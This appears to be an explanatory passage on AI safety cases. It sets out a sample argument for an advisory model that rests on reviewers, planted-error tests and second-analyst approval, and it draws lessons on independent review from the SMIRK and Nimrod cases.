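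For the advisory model, the main claim might be that analysts act on no more than about two dangerous recommendations a year. The argument could have four parts:

- **Use.** The office uses the model only for ordinary work, and the software blocks it during declared emergencies.
- **Failures.** Reviewers checked every answer for a year and found no severe failure. They caught 64% of planted errors of the relevant kind, so the upper limit is 4.7 severe failures a year.
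- **Safeguard.** A second analyst has to approve each recommendation. In a separate test with planted errors, second analysts caught half, which brings the limit down to about 2.4.
- **Changes.** The supplier can't alter the model without telling the operator, and a new version starts again without a record.

Setting out the argument this way makes it easy for a critic to ask whether real errors are harder to spot than planted ones, or whether the second analyst misses the same errors as the reviewers. The operator has to decide whether two dangerous recommendations a year are acceptable. If they aren't, more documentation won't change that, and the office will have to restrict the model further or do without it.

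Doubts about the separate claims also add up. If an argument depends on five claims and there is 95% confidence in each, confidence that all five are true could be as low as 75%. A short argument with a modest conclusion may therefore be more convincing than a long one with an ambitious conclusion.

Complete public safety cases for AI are rare. In 2022 a group of Swedish researchers and engineers released one for SMIRK, a research system that uses a camera and radar to recognise pedestrians and brake for them. They published the software with the safety case, so anyone can check how the requirements, training data and test results fit together. They limited SMIRK to a narrow range of driving conditions and added a safety cage that rejects images unlike those in the training data. The case is a good example for a small operator to copy, but all of its evidence comes from a simulator, and that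 evidence can't show that SMIRK would be safe on a real road.

SMIRK's developers also wrote its safety case, as developers usually do. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, has long warned that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft, completed in 2005. A year later, leaking fuel caught fire on a Nimrod over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry found that the people who worked on the safety case had missed the danger and left 40% of the hazards they listed unresolved. They had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years.

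An operator can guard against this by giving the finished case to someone who had no part in writing it and asking them to find the most likely way its main claim could be false. In an office of 40 people, that person will probably have to come from outside.
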